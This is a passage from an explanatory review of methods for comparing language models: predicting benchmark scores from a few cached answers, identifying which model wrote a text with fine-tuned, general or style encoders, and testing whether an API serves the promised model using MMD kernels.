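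The activation statistics and the output features led to different mistakes. With activations, half of the 14 errors were confusions between medicine and creative writing, which Rane attributes to both being English prose. That confusion disappeared with the output features, which fits what general-purpose encoders learn in training, since medical advice and short stories are about different things even when their sentences are similar. The most common confusion with the output features was between code and mathematics (4 of 13 errors), where the training answers are symbolic and go step by step.

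MiniLM was therefore enough to recognise broad subjects much better than chance, but a simple count of words might have done as well. Rane gives no result for token frequencies alone. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, compared BERT's vectors with weighted word counts for recognising ambiguous sentences. One classifier trained on BERT's vectors reached 58% accuracy, better than the 50% expected from guessing but worse than the 66% reached with word counts.

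Rane also did not try any other sentence encoder. Rane deliberately chose five very different subjects and expects finer distinctions, such as between two medical specialities, to be harder. A medical encoder would be more likely to help with those than with telling medicine from code.

### The same encoder without a trained classifier

In an earlier study, *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) used MiniLM for nearly the same purpose and found that it performed poorly. They fine-tuned three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 15 times each, with three fine-tunes in each of five subjects (law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and code). Each subject had one dataset, and the three fine-tunes of a model in that subject used separate sets of 3,000 examples from it.

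They then sent each model five versions of an empty instruction template, with only "Please provide a response." as the instruction. For their own method, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted those of the original model and averaged the differences over the five prompts. As one of the alternatives, they encoded the models' written answers with MiniLM.

To compare the methods, they used the *silhouette score*. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models of the same subject, and b its average distance to the models of the nearest other subject. The score is

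(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all models. It is close to 1 when each subject forms a tight, separate group, and negative when models tend to be nearer to another subject than to their own. The team repeated the comparison with five subsets of an instruction dataset, Tulu v2, that differ more in format and style than in subject.

| Groups and method | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
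| Five subjects, MiniLM on answers | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Five subjects, activation differences | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Five Tulu subsets, MiniLM on answers | 0.06 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Five Tulu subsets, activation differences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

These groups should have been easier to find than Rane's, because the three models in each subject were trained on parts of the same dataset. But the groups were barely detectable with MiniLM.

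Rane suggests that both results are right and that they differ because they come from different readouts. On this account, MiniLM's vectors contain the subject, but larger differences between the models dominate the distances used to compute the silhouette score. A trained classifier can ignore those differences.

The silhouette score can be negative even when a classifier identifies every model's training subject correctly. Suppose an encoder gives each model two numbers, the first reflecting how wordy the model is and the second its training subject. Two medical models are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and two coding models are at (0, 1) and (10, 1). The medical models are 10 apart, but each is only about 5.5 from the coding models on average, so the silhouette score is −0.45. A classifier that uses only the second number gets all four right.

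Some of the gap between the studies could come from rescaling the features, which needs no labels. Rane's classifier works on *standardised* features, meaning that each number is rescaled to vary equally across the models. In the example, standardising alone raises the silhouette score from −0.45 to 0.17, because wordiness no longer dominates.

Other research makes Rane's explanation plausible. Bhattacharya and colleagues found cases where a classifier accurately separated two kinds of sentence although a two-dimensional plot of the same vectors showed no clusters, and they advise training a classifier before drawing conclusions from such a plot. But simpler methods sometimes do nearly as well as trained classifiers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which looks for concepts in language models' activations, a simple difference between group averages recovered about 97% of what trained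 classifiers achieved, though it missed information about a few concepts that the classifiers found.

Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on the two studies, which differ in much more than the readout. Rane's base model is about a tenth the size of the others. Rane's subjects include non-English text, which is probably easy to spot, while Xu and colleagues' include law and common sense. The number of prompts could matter most. Xu and colleagues note that most answers to their empty template were repetitive and generic, and that only some revealed the specialisation, as when a coding model began to write a function for finding prime numbers. If one answer in ten revealed the subject, a set of five would contain no revealing answers 59% of the time, and no readout could then find the subject. A set of 200 would almost certainly contain several.

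Rane has released the feature vectors, so a few lines of code would be enough to compute the silhouette score of the 36 MiniLM averages, with and without standardising. A low score would support Rane's explanation, while a high one would point to the prompts or the models instead. The reverse test, training a classifier on the MiniLM vectors of Xu and colleagues, would be just as informative.

A trained readout needs labelled fine-tunes of the same base model, although Rane made them within a $30 computing budget. With 384 numbers per model and only 34 models to learn from, a classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training set, so only its accuracy on unseen datasets shows how well it works.

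### Predicting benchmark scores from a few answers

The same kind of map can replace part of a large evaluation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and running one in full can require thousands of answers. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, tried to predict a new model's score from a handful of its answers, plus the stored answers and known scores of other models.

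They pose m of the benchmark's questions to the new model and build an eight-dimensional DKPS map from all the models' answers to those questions. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the known models' scores from their positions, and apply it to the new model's position to estimate its score without grading its answers. The obvious alternative, the *sample score*, is the new model's average grade on the m questions.

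The data came from HELM-Lite (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public leaderboard, and covered up to 95 models and four benchmarks: LegalBench for legal reasoning, MedQA for medical exam questions, WMT-14 for translation and MATH for competition mathematics. When predicting a model's score, the team left out every model from the same developer so that the regression could not rely on a near-copy. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

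| Benchmark and method | 1 query | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, sample score | 0.462 | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| LegalBench, DKPS | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| MedQA, sample score | 0.429 | 0.177 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| MedQA, DKPS | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14, sample score | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| WMT-14, DKPS | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| MATH, sample score | 0.353 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
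| MATH, DKPS | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

With one query, the map does far better than the sample score, but the sample score is a weak comparison there because a single exam question gives a score of either 0 or 1. A baseline that predicts the other models' average score, without querying the new model, has an error of 0.093 on LegalBench and 0.131 on MedQA. With one answer, the map's error is only 3% lower than this baseline on LegalBench and 11% lower on MedQA. With four answers, the map is clearly useful, with errors about a quarter below the baseline on both.

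On MATH, the sample score is more accurate than the map's prediction by 16 queries and much more accurate by 64. The sample score must converge on the true score as the sample approaches the full set of questions, while the regression keeps any error that comes from the map. The encoder may contribute to that error, because a wrong solution can differ from a right one only in the final number, and Deng and colleagues found that numbers affect sentence vectors very little. Averaging the two predictions, with more weight on the sample score as m grows, reduces the error at 64 queries only to 0.061.

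### What the law and medicine results depend on

Helm, Johnson and Priebe used no sentence encoder on LegalBench or MedQA, so the rows for those benchmarks are not evidence that a general-purpose encoder copes well with specialist text. Both benchmarks have multiple-choice answers, which the team turned into *one-hot* vectors, with one position per option and a 1 for the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. They used a general-purpose encoder, Google's gemini-embedding-001, only for the free-text answers of MATH and WMT-14.

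With one-hot vectors, the distance between two models depends only on how many questions they answer differently. Each question adds 0 to the squared distance if the models choose the same option and 2 if they choose different ones, so two models that disagree on k questions are √(2k) apart. One disagreement gives a distance of 1.41, and four give 2.83. The vectors don't encode what the options mean, so a wrong answer that would harm a patient counts the same as one that is nearly right.

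Such a map can still predict scores because similar models tend to have similar scores. Strong models often agree because each question has one right answer, while weak models go wrong in different ways. A new model that mostly agrees with strong models is therefore probably strong too. Leaving out the developer's other models removes near-copies but not this general pattern. The leaderboard runs from GPT-3-era systems to DeepSeek-V3, so knowing roughly where a model falls in that range already helps considerably in predicting its medical score.

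The free-text benchmarks do test the encoder. Predicting a model's score from a single encoded answer gives 20% less error on WMT-14 and 37% less on MATH than predicting the average of the other models' scores. The vector of one worked solution therefore contains information about a model's ability. The experiments cannot establish whether that information is the quality of the reasoning or something as superficial as length and layout, which also changed as models improved.

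The team compared six encoders on MATH's counting and probability questions. With one query, the best encoder, gemini-embedding-001, had an error of about 0.12, and the worst, MiniLM, had an error of about 0.15. Larger encoders were not consistently better. By 30 queries the six were about equal, and the team concludes that any modern sentence encoder will do once there are enough queries. But this part of MATH has only 39 questions, so 30 queries cover about three quarters of it, and the sample score was already as accurate as the map at about 10 queries. The choice of encoder therefore matters most when there are few queries, which is also when the method is worth using.

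The choice of readout mattered about as much. On MATH with one query, linear regression had an error of 0.148, compared with 0.178 for copying the score of the nearest model on the map. On MedQA with four queries, the errors were 0.094 and 0.120. The readout also matters for methods that use grades instead of encoded answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) greatly improved several existing methods by changing only the prediction step to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves.

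### When models have answered different questions

DKPS requires every model to answer the same questions, which is often not the case in stored evaluations. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this requirement by encoding the questions as well as the answers. To compare two models, they take every pair of answers, one from each model, and average the similarity of the answers, giving more weight to pairs whose questions are similar. They compute the same weighted average within each model and combine the three averages as in the formula for MMD.

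The change forced them to treat multiple-choice answers differently. An option letter such as B has a different meaning in each question, so they replaced each letter with the text of its option and encoded that text with gemini-embedding-001. Here a general encoder does process medical and legal answers, but only short phrases written by the examiners.

The team tested the method on 18 HELM-Lite tasks with 93 models, giving each model its own random questions. With one query per task, the method's error was 0.137, against 0.292 for the sample score. With eight, the sample score had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109, and a weighted average of the two had the lowest, 0.073. The improvement was largest on the benchmarks with free-text answers, which suggests that the short medical and legal phrases gave the encoder less information. The team varied the number of dimensions, the regression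 and the similarity functions, but not the encoder.

One of their comparisons helps show whether answers reveal anything beyond general ability. They predicted a model's scores on tasks it had not attempted at all, once from encoded answers to other tasks and once from the table of known scores alone. With all 93 models, the errors were almost identical, at 0.104 with the answers and 0.105 with the scores alone. With only ten models, using the answers lowered the error from 0.139 to 0.120. On a second collection of 45 newer models and 16 tasks, it lowered the error from 0.096 to 0.070. But each known score in that collection came from about 16 graded answers, so the encoded answers may have measured the same general ability with less noise.

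A better test of encoders for law or medicine would encode open-ended answers with both a general and a specialist encoder. It would then use each set of encodings to predict how far a model's score in that field is above or below what its results in other fields suggest, because a map that reflects only general ability could not predict that difference.

All of these methods depend on similar models, which also limits how well they work on a new, stronger model. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) reports that predictions became much worse as the reference models agreed less with the model under evaluation. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, argue that such methods fail where people need them most, on new models of unknown ability. In their comparison of 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than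 the reference models, and few methods then beat a simple baseline. Leaving out one developer at a time does not test how well a method handles stronger models, because other developers' models of similar strength stay in the reference set.

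## Telling which model wrote a text

The methods described so far compare models using many answers from each. Often, though, there is only one text and a list of models that might have written it. A teacher may want to know which chatbot produced an essay, or a developer may suspect that a rival trained on its model's outputs. Researchers also use this identification task to measure how much models differ, since no classifier could do better than guessing if two models wrote identically. The task is also a convenient test of encoders because the researcher knows which model wrote each text.

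### Training an encoder to name the source

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model in a group wrote a text. For each of several groups, they sent the same prompts to every model and collected 11,000 texts per model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They then added a layer with one output per model to a pretrained encoder and fine-tuned it on the training texts. Their default encoder was LLM2vec, which turns a large language model into a text encoder.

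In the group of five 2024 chat services (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), the classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the validation texts, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.3% among four small open models trained to follow instructions, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. It was 87.3% among the *base* versions of those four, which lack this training and only continue a given text. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

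Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would again give 25%. The classifier could separate the versions with 14 and 72 billion parameters 85.5% of the time, but those with 14 and 32 billion only 63.1%.

The hardest texts to tell apart came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word from its probabilities. For pairs of settings, accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. With five different temperatures, accuracy was 37.9%, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing, so temperature has some detectable effect on the text, though Sun and colleagues call this result only marginally better than guessing.

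These accuracies are all for single texts, and even a weak signal can become more reliable when combined across many texts from the same setting. If a classifier is right on 59.6% of texts, and its errors are independent and equally common for both settings, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right about 97% of the time.

### How much the starting encoder matters

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with four older encoders, fine-tuning each one for the task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

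| Starting encoder | Base models | Instruction-following models | Chat services |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2vec | 87.3 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| GPT-2 | 80.2 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| ELMo | 69.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| T5 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| BERT | 66.0 | 91.5 | 91.1 |

Replacing BERT with LLM2vec adds 6 points on the chat services and 21 points on the base models. The gain is probably smaller on the chat services because their responses contain obvious patterns that any encoder can pick up after fine-tuning. For example, GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", and the first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy. Base models continue web text in plain prose and their training data overlaps heavily, so the remaining differences are subtler and a weaker encoder misses more of them.

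The better encoder looks more important on the base models partly because there were more errors to remove. BERT's error rate was 8.9% on the chat services, about three times LLM2vec's 2.9%, and 34.0% on the base models, 2.7 times LLM2vec's 12.7%. Relative to BERT, LLM2vec reduced errors by a similar proportion in both groups.

The table doesn't show why LLM2vec does better, since it is newer than the others and builds on a much stronger language model. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and still beat BERT by 14 points on the base models. Both GPT-2 and the model inside LLM2vec were trained to predict the next token, which may suit the task because base models generate text the same way.

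### Which features identify a model

To find out what the classifiers rely on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new LLM2vec classifier on each altered version.

| Texts | Chat services | Instruction-following models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
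| Letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Shuffling the words barely lowered accuracy, so vocabulary alone identifies most texts. Sun and colleagues confirmed this with *TF-IDF* features, which count words and two-word phrases and give more weight to those that occur in few texts. A logistic regression on these features reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat services without a neural encoder. Letter frequencies were nearly the same for every model. Some of the 39% accuracy that remained after shuffling the letters may come from text length, which shuffling doesn't change.

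The paraphrases are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini rewrote each text, and the new classifier still recognised the original source more than 90% of the time for the chat services. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. But together the two tests show only that either kind of evidence is enough to identify the source. Shuffling destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary, while a paraphrase changes the vocabulary but may keep the order of the points, the level of detail and layout features such as bulleted lists, which usually survive even translation into Chinese.

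In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed more of these leftovers. They used 799 open-ended prompts and one model from each of eight families, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4 31B. A logistic regression on counts of words and short character strings identified the right model for 80.1% of the original texts and 68.2% of the full paraphrases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 53.9% when the team also cut the beginning and end of each paraphrase and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation. Visible form therefore accounts for a good part, but far from all, of what survives a paraphrase.

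Some of the remaining difference between models is in what they mention. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), Tao, Shi and colleagues asked several models to describe the same images, and a fine-tuned BERT identified the source of 99.5% of captions from four models. They then reduced the captions from three of these models to keywords, and a classifier still attributed 92.9% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Human volunteers who had studied 50 examples attributed 78% of full captions correctly.

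It is also easier to tell which model wrote a text when the prompt leaves the model more freedom. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on prompts that were not in its training data. It was right for 95% of answers that gave advice or argued a point, but for only 36% when the model had to rewrite a given text and 39% when it had to combine given sources. Tasks that largely fix the answer are therefore a poor choice for anyone who can choose the queries.

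### General encoders without fine-tuning

Modarres and colleagues also encoded each response with a general-purpose encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which was one of the encoders used in the system-prompt audit. They trained only a logistic regression on the vectors. Accuracy was 66.0%, well below the 80.1% from counting words and characters. Training an encoder to match meanings does little to preserve the small words and stock phrases that the counts capture.

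The team closed the gap by averaging the vectors of all eight models' responses to each prompt and subtracting this average from each vector. With the same encoder and the same kind of classifier, accuracy rose to 83.8%, slightly higher than with word counts. The original vectors already contained the models' signatures, but variation between prompts had obscured them. For example, two models' answers about pensions lie closer together than one model's answers about pensions and roses.

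The subtraction requires an answer from every candidate model to the same prompt, so it can't be used on an essay that comes without those answers. Researchers comparing models normally have them. The DKPS map already gets this benefit, because it compares models query by query and whatever they share on a query cancels out. The 66.0% therefore understates what a general encoder can do in a comparison on fixed queries.

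The general encoder was weak at telling closely related models apart. It separated Llama-3.1-70B from Llama-3.3-70B only 59.7% of the time, or 73.3% with the subtraction, where guessing gives 50%. Modarres and colleagues also made a graded series of LoRA fine-tunes by adding a growing fraction of the same trained change to a model's weights. Strongly changed versions could be distinguished from the original, but for Llama-3.1-8B, most neighbouring versions were nearly indistinguishable, even with all the features combined.

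A clear advantage of a general encoder over word counts is that it can work across languages. The team trained classifiers on English answers and tested them on Chinese ones, leaving out word and character counts, which depend on the language and script. Classifiers using the encoder's vectors scored 40.2%, or 59.1% with the subtraction. Those using features based on vocabulary statistics and grammar scored 16.8%, barely above guessing.

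If models differ enough, almost any encoder can be used to tell their texts apart. Tao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify which of three models wrote a caption. Without fine-tuning either encoder, they reached 99.7% accuracy with T5 and 94.1% with the text half of CLIP, which was built to match captions to images.

A model's choice of subject can also make the task easier. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy for naming the model family from encoded texts, and 49.6% for the individual model. The models in that study were largely free to choose their subjects. Qwen models produced many multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models produced almost no creative writing. General-purpose encoders are best at recognising such preferences, but this advantage disappears when every model answers the same questions.

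### Later versions and current models

Developers now release new versions every few months, so a classifier is soon used on text from models that were not in its training data. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Who's Behind the Text?*. They re-ran Sun and colleagues' method on five model families, training on about 30,000 texts from one version of each: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Mistral model and a Llama model. The texts were short plain prose of four kinds, such as news and product reviews, so the classifier could not rely much on formatting.

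ATLAS, a method built for comparison, doesn't use an encoder. It trains a small set of added weights for each of the five families, so that one language model can imitate any of them. For a new text, ATLAS calculates how probable each token is under each imitation, limits the influence of any single token, and picks the family with the best overall score. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 20%.

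| Test texts | Fine-tuned encoder | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of text | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Later versions, same kinds of text | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| Later versions, new kinds of text | 65.3 | 74.3 |

The near-perfect score of 2025 thus also holds for newer models, as long as the classifier was trained on texts from the exact version. It misclassified more than a quarter of the texts from later versions, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, even though it only had to identify the model family.

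Changing the training method did not help. Ko and colleagues trained the same starting encoder with three other methods, two of which teach it to group texts by source instead of predicting a label. All four methods scored between 70% and 72% on later versions. More data helped somewhat. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 30,000 texts per family raised the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy on later versions from 60% to 71% in one set of runs, but ATLAS reached 80% with the first 1,000.

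The good result on new kinds of text may depend on variety in the training data. Ko and colleagues also tested the methods on an older benchmark with seven small open models, where all the training texts are news articles. The fine-tuned encoder identified the correct model for 89.9% of other news articles but only 41.1% of essays. ATLAS did so for 95.7% of the essays, so the essays did contain enough information to tell the models apart, and the encoder had learned features that worked mainly for news.

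The strongest current models can identify the company whose model wrote some texts, without an encoder or any labelled texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They showed each text to a frontier model and asked which model had written it, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for 35% of those from the other eight companies.

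Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 10.7% of all texts. Release dates explain much of this. It identified 64% of the texts from the three oldest models but just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, presumably because its training data contained little or no text from those models. The accuracy of other frontier models varied widely. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for 59% of the texts from the big three, and for almost none of the texts from other companies. So prompting a frontier model is now a good way to find out which major company's model wrote a text, but telling two recent versions apart still takes labelled examples.

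Many of the errors involved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open models. The three best-performing models attributed at least 89% of the texts by these two to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers trained on Claude's outputs. An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how such training could cause these errors. They fine-tuned one base model on answers from Llama and, separately, on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. The features that identify a model's text may therefore come from the model that supplied its training data.

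### Encoders trained on human writing style

In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on labelled texts from people rather than from language models. They tested whether style encoders trained on human writing also separate the texts of language models.

Their main encoder, UAR, was trained on Reddit comments by five million users. Its training is contrastive, like that of the sentence encoders described at the start, but here a positive pair is two samples by the same user and a negative pair is two samples by different users. Because style is hard to recognise in a short comment, the encoder combines several comments into one vector.

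An encoder trained to identify authors can rely on topic instead of style, for example by using the word "bishop" to recognise a user who writes only about chess. UAR's training counters this by pairing samples that a user wrote at different times, possibly on different subjects. CISR, another style encoder, goes further by using Reddit's topical forums. Its positive pairs are by one user in different forums and its negative pairs are by different users in the same forum, so matching by topic would give the wrong answer.

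Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the encoders on reviews, encyclopedia articles and other texts from several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. They encoded a handful of texts by one model as a single reference vector. They then encoded equally large groups of other texts, some by the same model and some by people, and ranked the groups by cosine similarity to the reference. None of the style encoders in the table below was trained on text by language models.

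Their score is the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, using only the part with at most 1% false alarms. They rescaled it so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Encoder | Groups of 5 texts | Groups of 10 texts |
|---|---|---|
| UAR, trained on Reddit | 0.868 | 0.958 |
| UAR, trained on Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange | 0.886 | 0.968 |
| CISR | 0.839 | 0.933 |
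| General sentence encoder (SBERT) | 0.621 | 0.716 |

The style encoders far outperform SBERT, a small sentence encoder of the type Reimers and Gurevych introduced. Even with five texts, they score much higher than SBERT does with twice as many. A recent general encoder might do better than SBERT, but the comparison does not include one.

These scores measure how well an encoder separates one model's texts from human texts, which is easier than separating the texts of two models. In a two-dimensional plot of the style vectors, texts from different models formed separate groups, more clearly than with SBERT. But a plot is weak evidence, and the table has no score for telling models apart.

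Stylistic differences also persist in texts altered to evade detectors. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2026), Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews compared a style encoder with a general one on such texts, giving both the same 100 example texts. They measured the probability that a machine text ranks above a human one, which averaged 95% for the style encoder and 73% for the general encoder. On unaltered texts, the general encoder scored 67% and 73% in two sets of tests, so its low score on altered texts was due more to an already weak signal than to the alterations.

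### Learning style without author labels

Human authorship labels are plentiful on Reddit but scarce in many other places. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, replaced them with a reconstruction task. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes, and train an encoder called LUSR accordingly:

1. A language model paraphrases a text written by a person.
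2. A general sentence encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the original text into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. LUSR turns the same original into a second vector.
4. Another language model receives the paraphrase and both vectors, and tries to reproduce the original word for word.

Training adjusts LUSR to improve the reconstruction. The paraphrase and the first vector already supply the meaning, so LUSR helps most by encoding what they lack, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice. Letting the meaning encoder's weights change as well made the results worse, which supports this reasoning.

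LUSR scored 96 on the same kind of test as in 2024, with five reference texts and a scale where guessing gives 50. The best version of UAR scored 89, and a general sentence encoder scored 62. With a single reference text, the scores fell to 69, 61 and 52, respectively. One short text evidently shows too little of a model's style for any of these encoders to work reliably with so few false alarms.

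LUSR's definition of style depends on the encoder that represents meaning, so whatever that encoder misses can end up in the style vector. For example, Deng and colleagues found that numbers barely affect sentence vectors. If a paraphrase dropped or garbled a figure, LUSR might record the change as style.

### Topic in style vectors

Critics of style encoders have long objected that the vectors still contain information about topic, because a writer's choice of topics helps to identify the writer. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured this effect in their 2026 paper on LUSR with an existing test that forces a choice between style and content.

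In one example, the anchor sentence is "u coming 2nite?" The first candidate, "gonna grab food, want smth?", has the same style but a different meaning, while the second, "Will you be attending this evening?", has the same meaning but is formal. An encoder passes if the anchor's vector is closer to the first candidate's. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Style over content (%) | Recognising human authors |
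|---|---|---|
| LUAR (the same type of encoder as UAR) | 5 | 78 |
| CISR | 24 | 70 |
| LUSR | 25 | 74 |
| StyleDistance | 30 | 73 |

All four encoders placed the sentence with the same content closer than the one with the same style in most cases, and LUAR did so 95% of the time. CISR's forum-based pairs reduced this problem but did not solve it. Even StyleDistance, which was trained on artificial examples written to separate style from content, placed the sentence with the same style closer only 30% of the time.

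The last column shows how well each encoder can tell whether two texts have the same human author, with 50 being the score for guessing. LUAR scored highest, despite its poor result on style over content. Topic may help identify an author because people tend to return to the same subjects. The sentence test may also be unfair to LUAR, which combines several longer texts because one sentence shows little style.

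If each language model has written about different things, a style encoder's vectors may differ because of subject rather than style. If the models have all answered the same queries, they share most of the topic, and subtracting the average vector for each query should remove what they share, as it did for OpenAI's encoder. Differences in what each model mentions would remain, so a researcher interested only in style could not assume that the vectors exclude content.

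### Labels, new models and new topics

The approaches need very different amounts of labelled text. The classifiers of Sun and colleagues improved until they had around 10,000 training texts, and with ten they were about 40% accurate at telling the four instruction-following models apart. A style encoder needs 5 or 10 texts from a model, because it has already learned about style from human writing. Asking a frontier model to identify the source requires no labelled text.

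A fine-tuned classifier also assigns every text to one of the models it was trained on, even if another model wrote it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's texts to ChatGPT. They would have to retrain the classifier to add a new model. With a style encoder, they could encode a few of the new model's texts and use them as another reference.

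A detector that does better on new models can also do worse on new topics. Rivera Soto and colleagues fine-tuned LUSR to separate machine text from human text and compared it with Longformer, a classifier trained on the same data without a style encoder. On models absent from the training data, the LUSR detector scored 97 and Longformer 93. On new subject areas, the LUSR detector scored 91 and Longformer 95. Stylistic features seem to carry over better to a new model than to a new kind of writing, perhaps because a patent and a forum post call for different styles whoever writes them.

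None of these studies compares a style encoder, a general encoder and a fine-tuned classifier on telling current models apart. The responses that Modarres and colleagues collected would suit such a test, since all eight models answered the same prompts. To justify its use there, a style encoder would have to beat the 83.8% that a general encoder reached after the subtraction. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for style encoders rests on their success at distinguishing model-written text from human-written text with very few examples.

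## Checking whether an API serves the promised model

Many companies host the same openly published model and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send queries and receive responses. To save money, a company may *quantize* the model (store its weights with fewer bits) without telling customers. It may also fine-tune the model or add a *watermark*, a slight bias in word choice that lets the company recognise the text later.

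Such changes can leave the meaning of the answers almost unchanged. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and that an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A general-purpose sentence encoder may therefore be poor at detecting these changes.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses no encoder. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several completions of each prompt from both. The auditor then computes the MMD between the two samples, comparing only completions of the same prompt. To learn how large an MMD chance alone produces, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples from the trusted copy and computed the MMD between them.

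### Three ways to compare strings

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues compared three kernels that work directly on tokens:

- The *exact-match* kernel is 1 if the two completions are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The *all-substrings* kernel takes every run of consecutive tokens, multiplies the number of times it occurs in one completion by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the results.
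- The *Hamming* kernel lines up the completions position by position and counts the positions that hold the same token. A special padding token fills the end of the shorter completion.

The table gives the similarity of the invented completion "The bank opened in London in 1972" to two other completions. Each word counts as one token, and padding brings the completion to eight positions.

| Other completion | Exact match | All substrings | Hamming |
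|---|---|---|---|
| The bank first opened in London in 1972 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| The bank opened in Paris in 1972 | 0 | 15 | 7 |

The extra word "first" pushes every later word one place to the right, so only "The" and "bank" still line up. The second completion differs only in the city, and its padding matches too. The Hamming kernel therefore treats a harmless extra word as a large difference and a changed fact as a small one.

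That would be a serious fault in a measure of meaning, but the test only requires completions from the same source to be more alike, on average, than completions from different sources.

### Coarse features and universal features

Gao and colleagues argue that a kernel's features can be too coarse or too fine. If the only feature is whether a program written by the model passes its tests, two models that pass equally often look identical, however different their programs are.

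The exact-match and all-substrings kernels are *universal*, meaning the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough samples, either kernel can reveal any difference. But if an auditor collects ten long completions of each prompt from each source, and no two are the same, the exact-match similarity is zero both within and between the samples. The estimated distance is therefore zero whichever models produced them.

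The Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, so it can't detect differences that lie only in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the distance computed with this kernel is zero, even though the models never give the same answer.

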